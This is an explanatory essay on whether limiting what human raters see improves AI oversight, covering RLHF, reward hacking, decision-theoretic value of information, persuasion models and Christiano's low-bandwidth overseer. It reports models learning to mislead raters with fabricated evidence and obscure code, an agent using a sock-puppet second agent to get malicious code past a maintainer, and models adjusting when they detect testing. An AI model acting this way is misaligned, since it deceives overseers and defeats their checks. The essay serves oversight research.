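# Does restricting what human raters see make oversight safer or only blinder?

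## What is kept from human raters, and why?

Human raters are people whom AI developers pay or ask to grade what an AI system produces. They read an answer, a program or the record of a finished task, then record whether it is correct, how good it is, or which of two versions they prefer. Developers use these grades to measure and train their systems, so problems that raters miss can end up in a system's behaviour. Some researchers propose showing raters less, because raters can't be misled by text they don't read. But a rater who has not read a document will not notice that an answer misquotes it.

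Contract workers do much of this work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, who grade and rewrite AI responses for wages starting at $16 an hour. A union organiser estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten such contractors.

### How a rating trains a model

Raters' judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind and divides it into four steps. First, raters rank different outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters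 would score any output, including the many that no person will read. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that outputs with high predicted scores become more likely.

Raters usually compare two outputs because people are inconsistent when they assign absolute scores, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Suppose they preferred response y to response y′ for the prompt x. The reward model assigns each response a number, and training, in its usual form, lowers the quantity

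−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the quantity is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and climbs to 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in whichever direction the raters chose. Nothing in the formula refers to whether y was true.

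Training can reward a model for causing raters to make mistakes. If raters tend to prefer answers containing a quotation and seldom look the quotation up, the reward model learns to score quotations highly. Reinforcement learning then produces more of them, including invented ones, since an invented quotation earns as much reward as a real one. One rater's isolated mistake does little damage because other raters' mistakes in other directions offset it, but shared tendencies do not cancel out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a tired rater who may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better, a correlation that training later exploits. There is some evidence that shared errors are common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency among raters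 in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The general problem is called reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing the intended task any better. To detect it, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that people tend to lump together as "reward": whether an output is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and the score from a reward model, the automatic stand-in for that person. RLHF directly optimizes only the score. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage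 points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The models were small and are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Part of the worry, according to the Forbes Australia report *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that RLHF gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than to help, and that increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and when a human maintainer stood in its way, it set up a second agent, posing as an ordinary user,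 to make the request look reasonable. Much like a rater, the maintainer had to approve or refuse work based on what the system supplied.

Christiano also said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He still thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

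### What raters see

A restriction, in the sense used here, is any deliberate limit on what a rater sees, how much of it, or for how long. Five kinds are common:

- Hidden source material. In some experiments on debate, where two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, the judge sees short verified quotations from a text and never the text itself.
- Hidden AI reasoning or confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave some raters the search results and quotations that a fact-checking assistant had found, and withheld its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.
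- Capped length. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, allowed at most 2,000 words of conversation before the answer that raters had to judge.
- Capped time. Raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a question and ten for a program.
- Hidden identity. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional work, asked experts to rank pieces of work with no label to show which model or person had made them.

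A system's identity is hard to hide from raters. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that experts may have guessed the origin of some work from its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Actual protocols mix these limits with generous access. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of how efficiently AI agents complete customer-service tasks, raters read full transcripts along with the task and the grading rubric. They do not see which model did the work, how many steps it took, its score on the automatic metrics or what another rater decided. In *LH-Bench* (2026), raters compare two finished interfaces and can open the original design with one click, but they cannot see the agents' names or the scores from AI graders. *PADMÉ* (2026) puts the agent's tool list, the policy it had to follow and any knowledge base behind buttons, closed by default,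 and tells raters that most pairs need none of it. Strictly speaking, this withholds nothing, but a rater in a hurry may never open the policy that the agent broke.

Two protocols from 2025 show in more detail what raters work with. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected comparisons to train reward models. Each rater saw the conversation and two responses from different models, graded both for correctness, clarity and other qualities, and wrote a short justification of their final preference. Raters could use a search engine but no AI tools, and three to five people judged each pair. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters only whether a single sentence from an AI response was accurate. Raters did their own research online in sessions of an hour or two, and those without assistance averaged about 25 ratings an hour, or roughly two and a half minutes each. In a later round, which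 used only sentences the AI checker was less sure about, the pace across all groups fell to about 14 an hour.

Some kinds of rating take less than two and a half minutes. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged under a minute for a simple judgment of helpfulness or harmlessness. But the experts in *GDPval*, who had the request and its reference files, needed over an hour for each comparison, and those in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), who worked through source code and execution traces, averaged 68 minutes a case.

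Some limits on what raters see are meant to protect their judgment. Developers hide a model's name so that its reputation does not affect the grade, and Jain and colleagues tested versions of their assistant that gave no verdict because people may follow one too readily. Other limits, such as those on time, save money. Wen and colleagues note that untimed expert review is too expensive for training at scale, and Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relayed a Bloomberg report that people grading Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. Still other limits protect confidential information. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to skip any task containing real personal information, and *GDPval* leaves out work that depends on such information or on proprietary software.

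The motive for a restriction matters when interpreting the evidence. People who hide something to protect raters are claiming that raters judge better without it, which an experiment can test. No such claim is involved when a budget dictates a three-minute limit, and the fact that such limits are common doesn't show that they are safe.

### Two worries

Much of the disagreement about restricting what raters see depends on what is hidden from them. Source material is the text, data or record that settles whether an answer is right, such as the passage behind a reading question or the log of what an agent did. Persuasive content is words produced by the system being judged, or on its behalf, to support its answer. A restriction can hide either one alone, but caps on time and length limit both. Some material is hard to classify. For example, when an assistant selects quotations from a web page,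 the words are source material but the selection is the assistant's. Jain and colleagues therefore warned their raters that the quoted text really did come from the page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

People who favour restriction worry that a rater who reads everything will also read material that could mislead them. After RLHF, the question-answering model of Wen and colleagues supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Their programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests raters tended to devise, and its code was harder to read. Shah and colleagues have a related worry that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer and a persuasive explanation by a helpful AI assistant might always defer to the answer and so contribute nothing.

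The opposite worry is that raters who see too little cannot check the output. A rater without the source passage cannot tell a fabricated quotation from a real one, and a model trained against raters with a partial view may learn to confine its faults to what they do not see. *RideWay* had people audit a panel of AI judges and showed them the rubric and the state of the system as well as the transcript, on the grounds that a fair check requires the same information the panel had. Shah and colleagues set a higher ideal, in which feedback is as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Most restrictions move away from that ideal, so the case for them has to be that real raters, whose attention is limited, were never near it.

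The experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with either explanation. Its raters could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. The result could be due to the argument printed beside the answer or to raters not having time to finish the passage. Every rater of the questions faced both, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

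### Counting the mistakes

A rater can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Suppose a rater judges ten answers, six right and four wrong, first alone and then with an AI assistant that calls all ten correct.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 6) | 3 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives) | 3 | 0 |
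| Wrong answers rejected (of 4) | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 1 | 3 |
| Correct judgments (of 10) | 6 | 7 |

Average accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, but the rater now accepts three times as many wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from one in four to one in three. Average accuracy still improves because both kinds of mistake count equally, so accepting three more right answers outweighs accepting two more wrong ones. In training, the two mistakes have different effects. A false negative discourages good answers that happen to look bad, which is a real loss, but a false positive rewards whatever made the bad answer look good.

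The table also shows a case of over-reliance, which means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the cases the assistant gets wrong. Here the assistant misjudges the four wrong answers, and the rater's score on them drops from three to one. Over-reliance can also cause false negatives, if the assistant wrongly condemns a good answer and persuades the rater.

Both measures require splitting the results before averaging them. Wen and colleagues compared false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the model's accuracy could not distort the comparison. With one of their two reward models, raters accepted 41% of those wrong answers before training and 65% after. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the assistant's verdict was correct. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were no more accurate overall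 than raters working alone, because they did better when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong.

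## How could seeing less ever lead to a better judgment?

According to standard decision theory, it couldn't. A judge who reasons perfectly never expects to do worse by looking at free information, so has no reason to avoid an AI assistant's reasoning or verdicts. Yet the raters in the experiment by Jain and colleagues gained nothing overall from reading them. Anyone who wants to restrict what raters see has to explain how real raters differ from the perfect judge.

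### Free information and the perfect judge

The best-known version of the result is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and finds earlier versions in a 1954 book by Leonard Savage, a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race when a probability based only on the jockey is, in its own way, just as correct. Good's answer was that if a person must choose among several acts and can first make an observation at no cost, their expected payoff from looking and then choosing is at least as high as from choosing straight away.

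Someone who looks first can pick the best act separately for each thing they might see, whereas someone who doesn't look has to pick one act to cover every case. Write f(j, k) for what act j adds to the expected payoff through the cases where the observation turns out to be k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. The left can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can still pick the same act whatever they saw. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

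Suppose a rater judges 200 answers, half of them right, and sees one quotation from the source for each. The quotation supports 75% of the right answers and counts against 75% of the wrong ones, so it supports 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Without it, the rater can expect to judge 100 answers correctly. By accepting the answers it supports and rejecting the rest, the rater judges 150 correctly. Now suppose that 180 of the 200 answers are right. The quotation counts against 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so even an answer it counts against is more likely to be right than wrong. A perfect judge who cares only about accuracy therefore accepts everything and judges 180 correctly with or without the quotation, so seeing it neither helps nor does harm.

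The mathematician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is better than another for every decision anyone might face exactly when someone could produce the worse source by adding noise to the better one, which statisticians call garbling. Hiding part of what a rater sees is an extreme form of garbling, so a perfect judge with the full view does at least as well on every task as one with a restricted view. For questions with two possible answers, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, which for a rater are false positives and false negatives.

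### Where the assumptions fail

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". According to Wheeler, the argument assumes that people will choose the best act given what they then believe, keep the same preferences and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Looking must also take no time, effort or money.

Interested parties select much of what raters read. An AI system that has learned to win approval will choose a quotation that seems to support its answer. Suppose a passage contains five candidate quotations, each with an independent 25% chance of seeming to support a wrong answer and a 75% chance of seeming to support a right one. The system can then find a supportive quotation for 76% of wrong answers and nearly all right ones. A rater who assumes the quotation was drawn at random will think such support is three times as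 likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, when the true ratio is about 1.3. A perfect judge would know how the system had searched and would discount the quotation, but a rater usually doesn't know. Even a receiver who knows how the information was selected isn't fully protected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) derives the conditions under which a sender gains from designing the information that such a receiver gets.

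Raters may also give an argument more weight than it deserves. Savage's remark assumes that people can set an observation aside, which is hard to do after reading a fluent case for a wrong answer. Good's proof assumes that the informed person makes the best choice after every observation. Someone who chooses badly after some observations can end up worse off for having looked.

Seeing less can also help because raters have limited attention. The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were short of time, so reading the model's argument left them less time for the passage. Defenders of Good's principle rightly reply that this is not a counterexample, because the principle assumes that learning takes no time or effort. But a developer still has to decide how raters should spend the time they have.

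Even perfect reasoners can do worse by knowing more. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players, call them Ann and Ben, don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. Ben's best move is then a safe one that also suits Ann, and each gets a payoff of 2. If Ben learns the state and Ann knows that he has, he has a more profitable move that would leave her with nothing, so she protects herself and he gets at most 1.5. Ben's knowledge hurts him by changing what Ann does. Something similar can happen when a model trains on ratings, because what raters can see affects what the model learns to produce.

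Wheeler also considers people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Suppose a rater thinks an answer has exactly a 50% chance of being right, then hears the verdict of an assistant that might be correct anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. Whichever verdict the assistant gives, the rater can now say only that the answer's chance of being right is between 10% and 90%. A rater who judges each option by its worst case might sensibly prefer not to hear the verdict.

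Information that helps one member of a group can make the group's judgment worse. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) describes a fingerprint examiner who knows the result of a DNA test on the same print. Because DNA testing is more reliable, knowing the result makes the examiner right more often. But if the examiner's conclusion agrees with the DNA result, a court that hears both will count the DNA evidence twice. Panels of raters can have the same problem, which is a good reason to hide each rater's decision from the others, as *RideWay* does.

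### How much a persuasive explanation could cost

The rater in the earlier example accepts an answer when the quotation supports it and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the AI system adds a persuasive explanation that makes the rater accept 40% of the answers they would have rejected, whether right or wrong. Without the explanation, the rater rejects 25% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. With it, they accept an additional 10% of all right answers, but also an additional 30% of all wrong ones.

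| | Quotation and explanation | Quotation only | Neither (coin toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 45% | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 55% | 25% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 75% are right | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 90% are right | 81% | 75% | 50% |

If half the answers are right, hiding the explanation raises accuracy from 65% to 75%. If 90% are right, hiding it lowers accuracy from 81% to 75%, though raters still accept fewer of the wrong answers (25% instead of 55%). Accuracy is the same either way when 75% of the answers are right. So the better the AI system is, the worse hiding the explanation will look on a test of average accuracy. The real raters in the experiment by Jain and colleagues showed the same split between right and wrong cases.

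The gain at 90% is misleading because the explanation in this example has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In the terms of *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, the quotation makes the explanation redundant, meaning that for any decision, the best use of both is no better than the best use of the quotation alone. The explanation helps only because the rater is too suspicious when nine answers in ten are right. Overturning 40% of rejections at random would also give 81%, and accepting every answer would give 90% but let through all the wrong ones.

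Accuracy is therefore a poor guide here, and a developer would do better to ask how much harm each kind of mistake does. When 900 of 1,000 answers are right, hiding the explanation prevents 30 false positives and adds 90 false negatives, so hiding it is worthwhile if a false positive does more than three times as much harm as a false negative.

The developer also can't easily undo the persuasion later. If it has only the persuaded rater's verdicts and wants to get false positives back down to 25%, it would have to randomly turn acceptances into rejections until it was rejecting 61% of right answers, compared with 25% for the rater who never saw the explanation. This added noise destroys information. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that garbling a signal in this way can only pull beliefs back toward where they started.

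All of this depends on the explanation being equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that it led the rater to reverse 60% of their mistaken rejections but only 20% of their correct ones. Hiding it would then make no difference to accuracy if half the answers were right, and would lower accuracy if more than half were. Experiments are needed to measure how much more persuasive true explanations are than false ones.

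If the quotation is hidden as well, the rater can only guess, and will on average accept the same share of wrong answers as right ones.

### A listener who can check only a little

If a rater can't check everything, it matters how they decide what to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request whether or not it deserves acceptance. Two facts determine whether it does. The speaker knows both, but the listener has time to check only one, like an employer who can call just one of a candidate's two previous bosses.

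Suppose each of the two facts has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the request deserves acceptance if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than check one score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which score to show and announcing in advance that only a score of at least 2/3 will be accepted. This rule is wrong one time in six, and no other rule is wrong less often.

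To prove that, Glazer and Rubinstein take one request that deserves acceptance and two that don't. One of the bad requests has the same first fact as the good one, and the other has the same second fact. If the listener accepts the good request after checking its first fact, the bad request that shares that fact can get through by making the same claim. If the listener checks the second fact instead, the other bad request can get through the same way. Under any rule, the chances of a mistake on the three requests add up to at least one.

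In this model, the speaker's claim helps the listener choose which fact to check, even though the listener never takes the speaker's word for anything. Sometimes the listener should choose what to check at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge can investigate only one of them. The judge can't tell from one testimony whether the two conflict. The best rule is for the judge to make the lawyer state what both witnesses said and then check one at random. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, the judge is wrong one time in six under this rule, compared with two in nine under the best rule without randomness. There is always a best rule that the listener has no reason to abandon after hearing the speaker.

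*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) presents an earlier model with five facts of equal weight, each favouring one of two sides. The right decision is the side that most of the facts favour. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie about them, but they raise only the ones that help their own side, and the listener has time for just two arguments. There are 32 possible combinations of which side each fact favours.

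| What the listener allows | Wrong decisions (of 32) |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins with any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One speaker, who needs two from the same group: facts 1, 2 and 3, or facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Two debaters, one fact each at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| Two debaters, one answering the other, under the best rule | 3 |
| All five facts | 0 |

Grouping the facts helps because a speaker with three facts in their favour must have two in the same group. The listener therefore never rejects a good case, and can accept only four bad ones instead of ten.

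When one debater answers the other, the best rule treats some replies as stronger than others, even though every fact counts equally. People seem to do this too. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals, in which an opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students had evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but could use only one. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, and no other city got more than 21%. Distance is irrelevant to the question, but a debater who passes over Manila seems to admit that education got worse there. In a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, which Glazer and Rubinstein summarise, a similar inference protects the listener against cherry-picking. The listener ranks the possible evidence in advance and, when the speaker shows one piece, assumes that everything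 ranked above it was unfavourable.

These rules minimise mistakes given the limit, but a listener with time for all five facts would make none. Glazer and Rubinstein mention two other ways to eliminate mistakes, both of which give debaters more freedom. One keeps the ban on lying but lets debaters concede facts that favour the other side. The other allows false claims, so one debater names three facts as favourable and the opponent wins by proving that any one of them isn't. The listener then has to see proof of at most one fact. But both methods rely on an opponent who knows all the facts and wants to win, and on a complete list of the facts that matter, which someone rating a long report or a large program rarely has.

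### Differences that a judge cannot see

If a judge can't tell two pieces of evidence apart, no rule for weighing evidence can make up for that. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of AI evaluation on this principle. The theory sorts everything a judge might see into cells, with two items in the same cell if the judge can't tell them apart. The judge has to give the same verdict on everything in a cell, so if a cell contains both a right answer and a wrong one, the judge will get one of them wrong, however carefully they reason. The listener who can check only one fact has this problem, because a good request and a bad one look the same if they differ only in the unchecked fact.

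One of Mahran's examples is a set of worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty kinds of solution. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten, and no rubric can help this judge separate valid reasoning from flawed. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning lets the pair tell all twenty apart, whereas a second judge who also reads only the answer adds nothing.

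The theory also helps in deciding what to hide. A model writes its own explanation, so in Mahran's view asking for one doesn't give the judge an independent source, whereas a log that the model cannot write does. If the judge checks the sources against each other, the model can use its explanation to conceal only what none of the sources outside its control show. In the example of the quotation and the explanation, only the quotation lets the judge make a useful distinction, so hiding the explanation loses nothing useful. It is less clear whether to hide a model's reasoning, because the reasoning and the answer come from the same computation. A model that doctors its reasoning may spoil its answer as well, and a judge who sees both may notice that they don't match.

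Mahran's theory leaves out persuasion. It describes what a judge could tell apart, not what a hurried person will make of the evidence, so an extra source either lets the judge draw new distinctions or changes nothing, much as in Good's theorem. The theory's cells also have sharp edges, while real perception is a matter of degree, as Mahran acknowledges. The theory therefore can't establish that people judge best with a full view. It does put a hard limit on what a judge can tell apart under any restriction, including that of the low-bandwidth overseer, who would read only inputs short enough for developers to check every possible one for attacks.

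## Would a rater who reads only tiny inputs be harder to manipulate?

Paul Christiano proposed the low-bandwidth overseer to protect people from messages that could turn them against their own task. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) lists blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as examples of such attacks. A message of a few words may be too short to contain an attack, and there may be few enough possible messages to check them all in advance. This reasoning is hard to fault for a single message, but it is much less clear that people who read so little could judge anything difficult, or that a group of them would be as safe as each member.

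The proposal is part of a training scheme called iterated amplification, which is meant for tasks too complicated for one person to do or judge. OpenAI's examples are designing a transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security. An overseer answers a hard question by handing parts of it to many assistants. A new AI model learns to give the answers the whole group would have given, copies of that model become the next assistants, and the process repeats.

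Working in groups protects against random failures. If each person behaves badly one day in a million, the others will nearly always outvote them. But an argument that persuades one careful person to sabotage the work will probably persuade ten similar people, so voting doesn't help against it. Christiano coined the term "security amplification" for the problem of organising people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

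Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much as they can in a period of between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set, including the original question and every answer from an assistant. The difference matters more as the group of overseers grows. If each member has an independent one-in-a-million chance of reading something that corrupts them, a group of a million has a 63% chance of containing at least one corrupted member. A corrupted high-bandwidth overseer can pass the whole argument that corrupted them on to the others, while a low-bandwidth overseer can send only messages that auditors have already checked.

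### Splitting a question

Suppose the question is whether some event was a cause of the Great Depression. One assistant might find out when the event happened, and another what economists wrote about it. Each can split their piece again. If a piece refers to a long document, the assistant gets a placeholder, which they can pass on without reading the document. The group therefore still has access to the source material, although no member sees much of it. By contrast, when a rater has a three-minute limit, most of the source may go unread.

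For the plan to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano measured complexity by imagining a well-meaning person who generates questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is −log µ(Q), so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, this imaginary person takes another random question and picks one of the N smaller questions that arise in answering it. If a small question Q′ could have come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

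µ(Q′) > Σᵢ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Suppose every question has 16 pieces and that 64 equally likely questions would all lead someone to ask when a particular event happened. The probabilities of those questions add up to 64 times the probability of any one of them, and dividing by 32 leaves twice the probability of one question. The piece is therefore more common than each question it came from, and so simpler. If only one question leads to the piece, the formula does not show that the piece is simpler. Each piece must therefore leave out enough that nobody could easily guess the original question from it, which for 16 pieces means about five bits of information. Christiano thought this definition was certainly not the right one and hoped for a better one.

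### How many messages can anyone check?

The number of possible messages grows very quickly with length. The table assumes that a message takes one minute to check and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Longest message allowed | Possible messages | Working years to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 8.7 |
| 2 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 10^8 | 833 |
| 7 words from the same vocabulary | 10^28 | about 10^23 |
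| 100 words from the same vocabulary | 10^400 | about 10^395 |

A thousand people could check every two-word message in under a year, but no conceivable workforce could check every seven-word message. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions contained no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe assuming this of 10^30 questions, and did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear. Saunders translates that range into 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image, or 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is far more predictable than random strings of words.

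Christiano did not expect anyone to check every message. A person who generates one question every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people can produce two million. He guessed that people actively looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, ten people searching for a year would find as many attacks as between 20 million and two billion random questions would. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a complete check. If exactly one of 100 million messages is an attack, two million random draws have a 2% chance of hitting it, and an adversary who finds it can use it every time.

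A complete check would also make the person unnecessary, because once somebody has recorded a good answer to every allowed message, a lookup table can replace the overseer. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables could do some task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

None of this justifies the limits that raters work under today. NVIDIA let its raters read up to 2,000 words of conversation, which allows 10^8000 possible inputs by the same count as in the table. A cap of that size may save time or keep raters attentive, but it leaves far too many inputs to check.

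### What gets lost in the splitting

People can do many things that they can't explain. A good translator of French draws on knowledge that they can use only when they see a sentence in context, so a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence will translate worse. Christiano accepted this loss. Once the task is split finely enough, the overseer might know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. Christiano hoped the group could still learn to make good use of outside sources, including human translators.

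Christiano had some reason to think splitting could work even for vision. In a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate as a method of AI oversight, two players argued about the contents of an image. A player might say it showed a cat because the ears were pointed, then defend that by describing the lines that formed an ear. If the players eventually disagreed about a single pixel, the judge could look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post replied that this works only for differences people can put into words. Most people can tell apart two friends who look alike, but might be unable to say how their faces differ, so the honest player would have no chain of claims to offer.

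Wei Dai, whose comments prompted much of Saunders's post, argued that the same problem affects the judgment that is supposed to keep the system safe. To understand an ambiguous request, an overseer needs a sense of the person making it and the situation. People often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous unless they know the language well, so an overseer who learned only from small pieces might take instructions too literally without realising it. Wei Dai also thought that outside experts wouldn't solve the problem. If the system asks them about large chunks, an attack could corrupt them too, and if it asks about small chunks, it won't get all the information it needs.

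Christiano called this a reasonable but not decisive objection, and distinguished bad intentions from mistakes. In his view, the small overseer did not have to understand people well at first, as long as it avoided pursuing harmful goals as the group grew and the group became more competent with size. Those conditions would be enough to prevent deliberate sabotage, but a well-meaning rater who misreads the task still approves wrong answers.

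Another possible remedy is to prepare overseers thoroughly. The limit applies only to what they read on the job, so AI researchers could spend years training them, writing manuals and looking for questions that trip them up. Wei Dai doubted that much human judgment would be left after such training. A person who follows written rules for each tiny input is working as a component in a hand-designed algorithm, and he saw little reason for developers not to run that algorithm on a computer. Christiano answered that even small inputs let people express much more than a hand-written program can, and that amplification could make an algorithm that is far too slow fast enough to use. Saunders agrees with Wei Dai that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and that the AI would learn from that instead of really learning to reason from humans.

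### Would it be too weak to compete?

Christiano's plan requires that a large enough group of very limited people be capable of almost any reasoning. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the same issue for iterated amplification and debate in general, asking whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally impossible for humans to understand. Low bandwidth makes the requirement harder to meet, because the group can use only reasoning that still works when split into tiny pieces.

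Even a group that could eventually solve any problem might take too much time or too many resources to train from. In the discussion of Wei Dai's objection, Christiano sketched how a group might work out the meaning of a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. It would try each way of cutting the sentence in two, ask what each half could mean, and then judge which combinations were plausible. Wei Dai had picked the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous, and Christiano conceded that the group would have to analyze it much more deeply to find the second reading. An ordinary AI translator instead learns from pairs of translated sentences, and that may be possible long before any AI could learn the linguistics that the group needs.

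Predicting a molecule's properties raises the same difficulty. A model might learn to do it from measurements alone, whereas a group working in explicit steps might have to simulate the quantum mechanics or even discover it. Christiano replied that the group could also use a pattern that works without knowing why. Someone would then have to show that relying on the pattern was safe, which is the kind of problem that small, checkable steps were supposed to remove.

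Correcting mistakes is harder too. If a customer sends back a bad translation, standard training adjusts the whole neural network automatically, but in a tree of small judgments there is no obvious way to find the one that went wrong. These drawbacks matter because a developer who can't accept them will use a less secure method. In a later discussion of how to oversee models during training, another researcher thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs.

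### Harmless pieces

A thousand people could check all 10^8 possible two-word messages in a year, but that would not check every combination of them. Fifty such messages can spell out any of 10^400 possible 100-word texts. Christiano argues that the text can't persuade anyone because nobody reads all of it, but the group as a whole still responds to it. If the pieces make up a harmful program, an overseer who sees two words at a time can't know this, and may help to run it while behaving perfectly well.

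Christiano recognised that people who are each cooperative need not be cooperative as a group. In one of his examples, one overseer asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values, and another asks which action is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but the description will be imperfect, so the group may now be pursuing a distorted version of what the user wants, and might calculate that it would do better if the user couldn't interfere. Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. Someone still has to know in advance that the original pair is dangerous, because an auditor who reads each question separately will find nothing wrong with either.

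Christiano thought applying security amplification to groups as well as individuals might deal with harmful patterns that spread from member to member. He expected that dealing with harmful goals that arise from innocuous steps would require progress in theory, and said the good sense of the people involved would not be enough.

### Who builds the overseer?

People may not be able to design all these small steps unaided, so a commenter on Saunders's post suggested that a high-bandwidth group could design the low-bandwidth overseer or act as the overseer itself. Another commenter asked how that would help, since an attack could corrupt the high-bandwidth group. The corrupted group might then hand over a design with the attack hidden in it, and corrupt the people who tried to check it. Auditors who read candidate attacks face a similar risk, since a successful attack might persuade them to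 mark it as safe.

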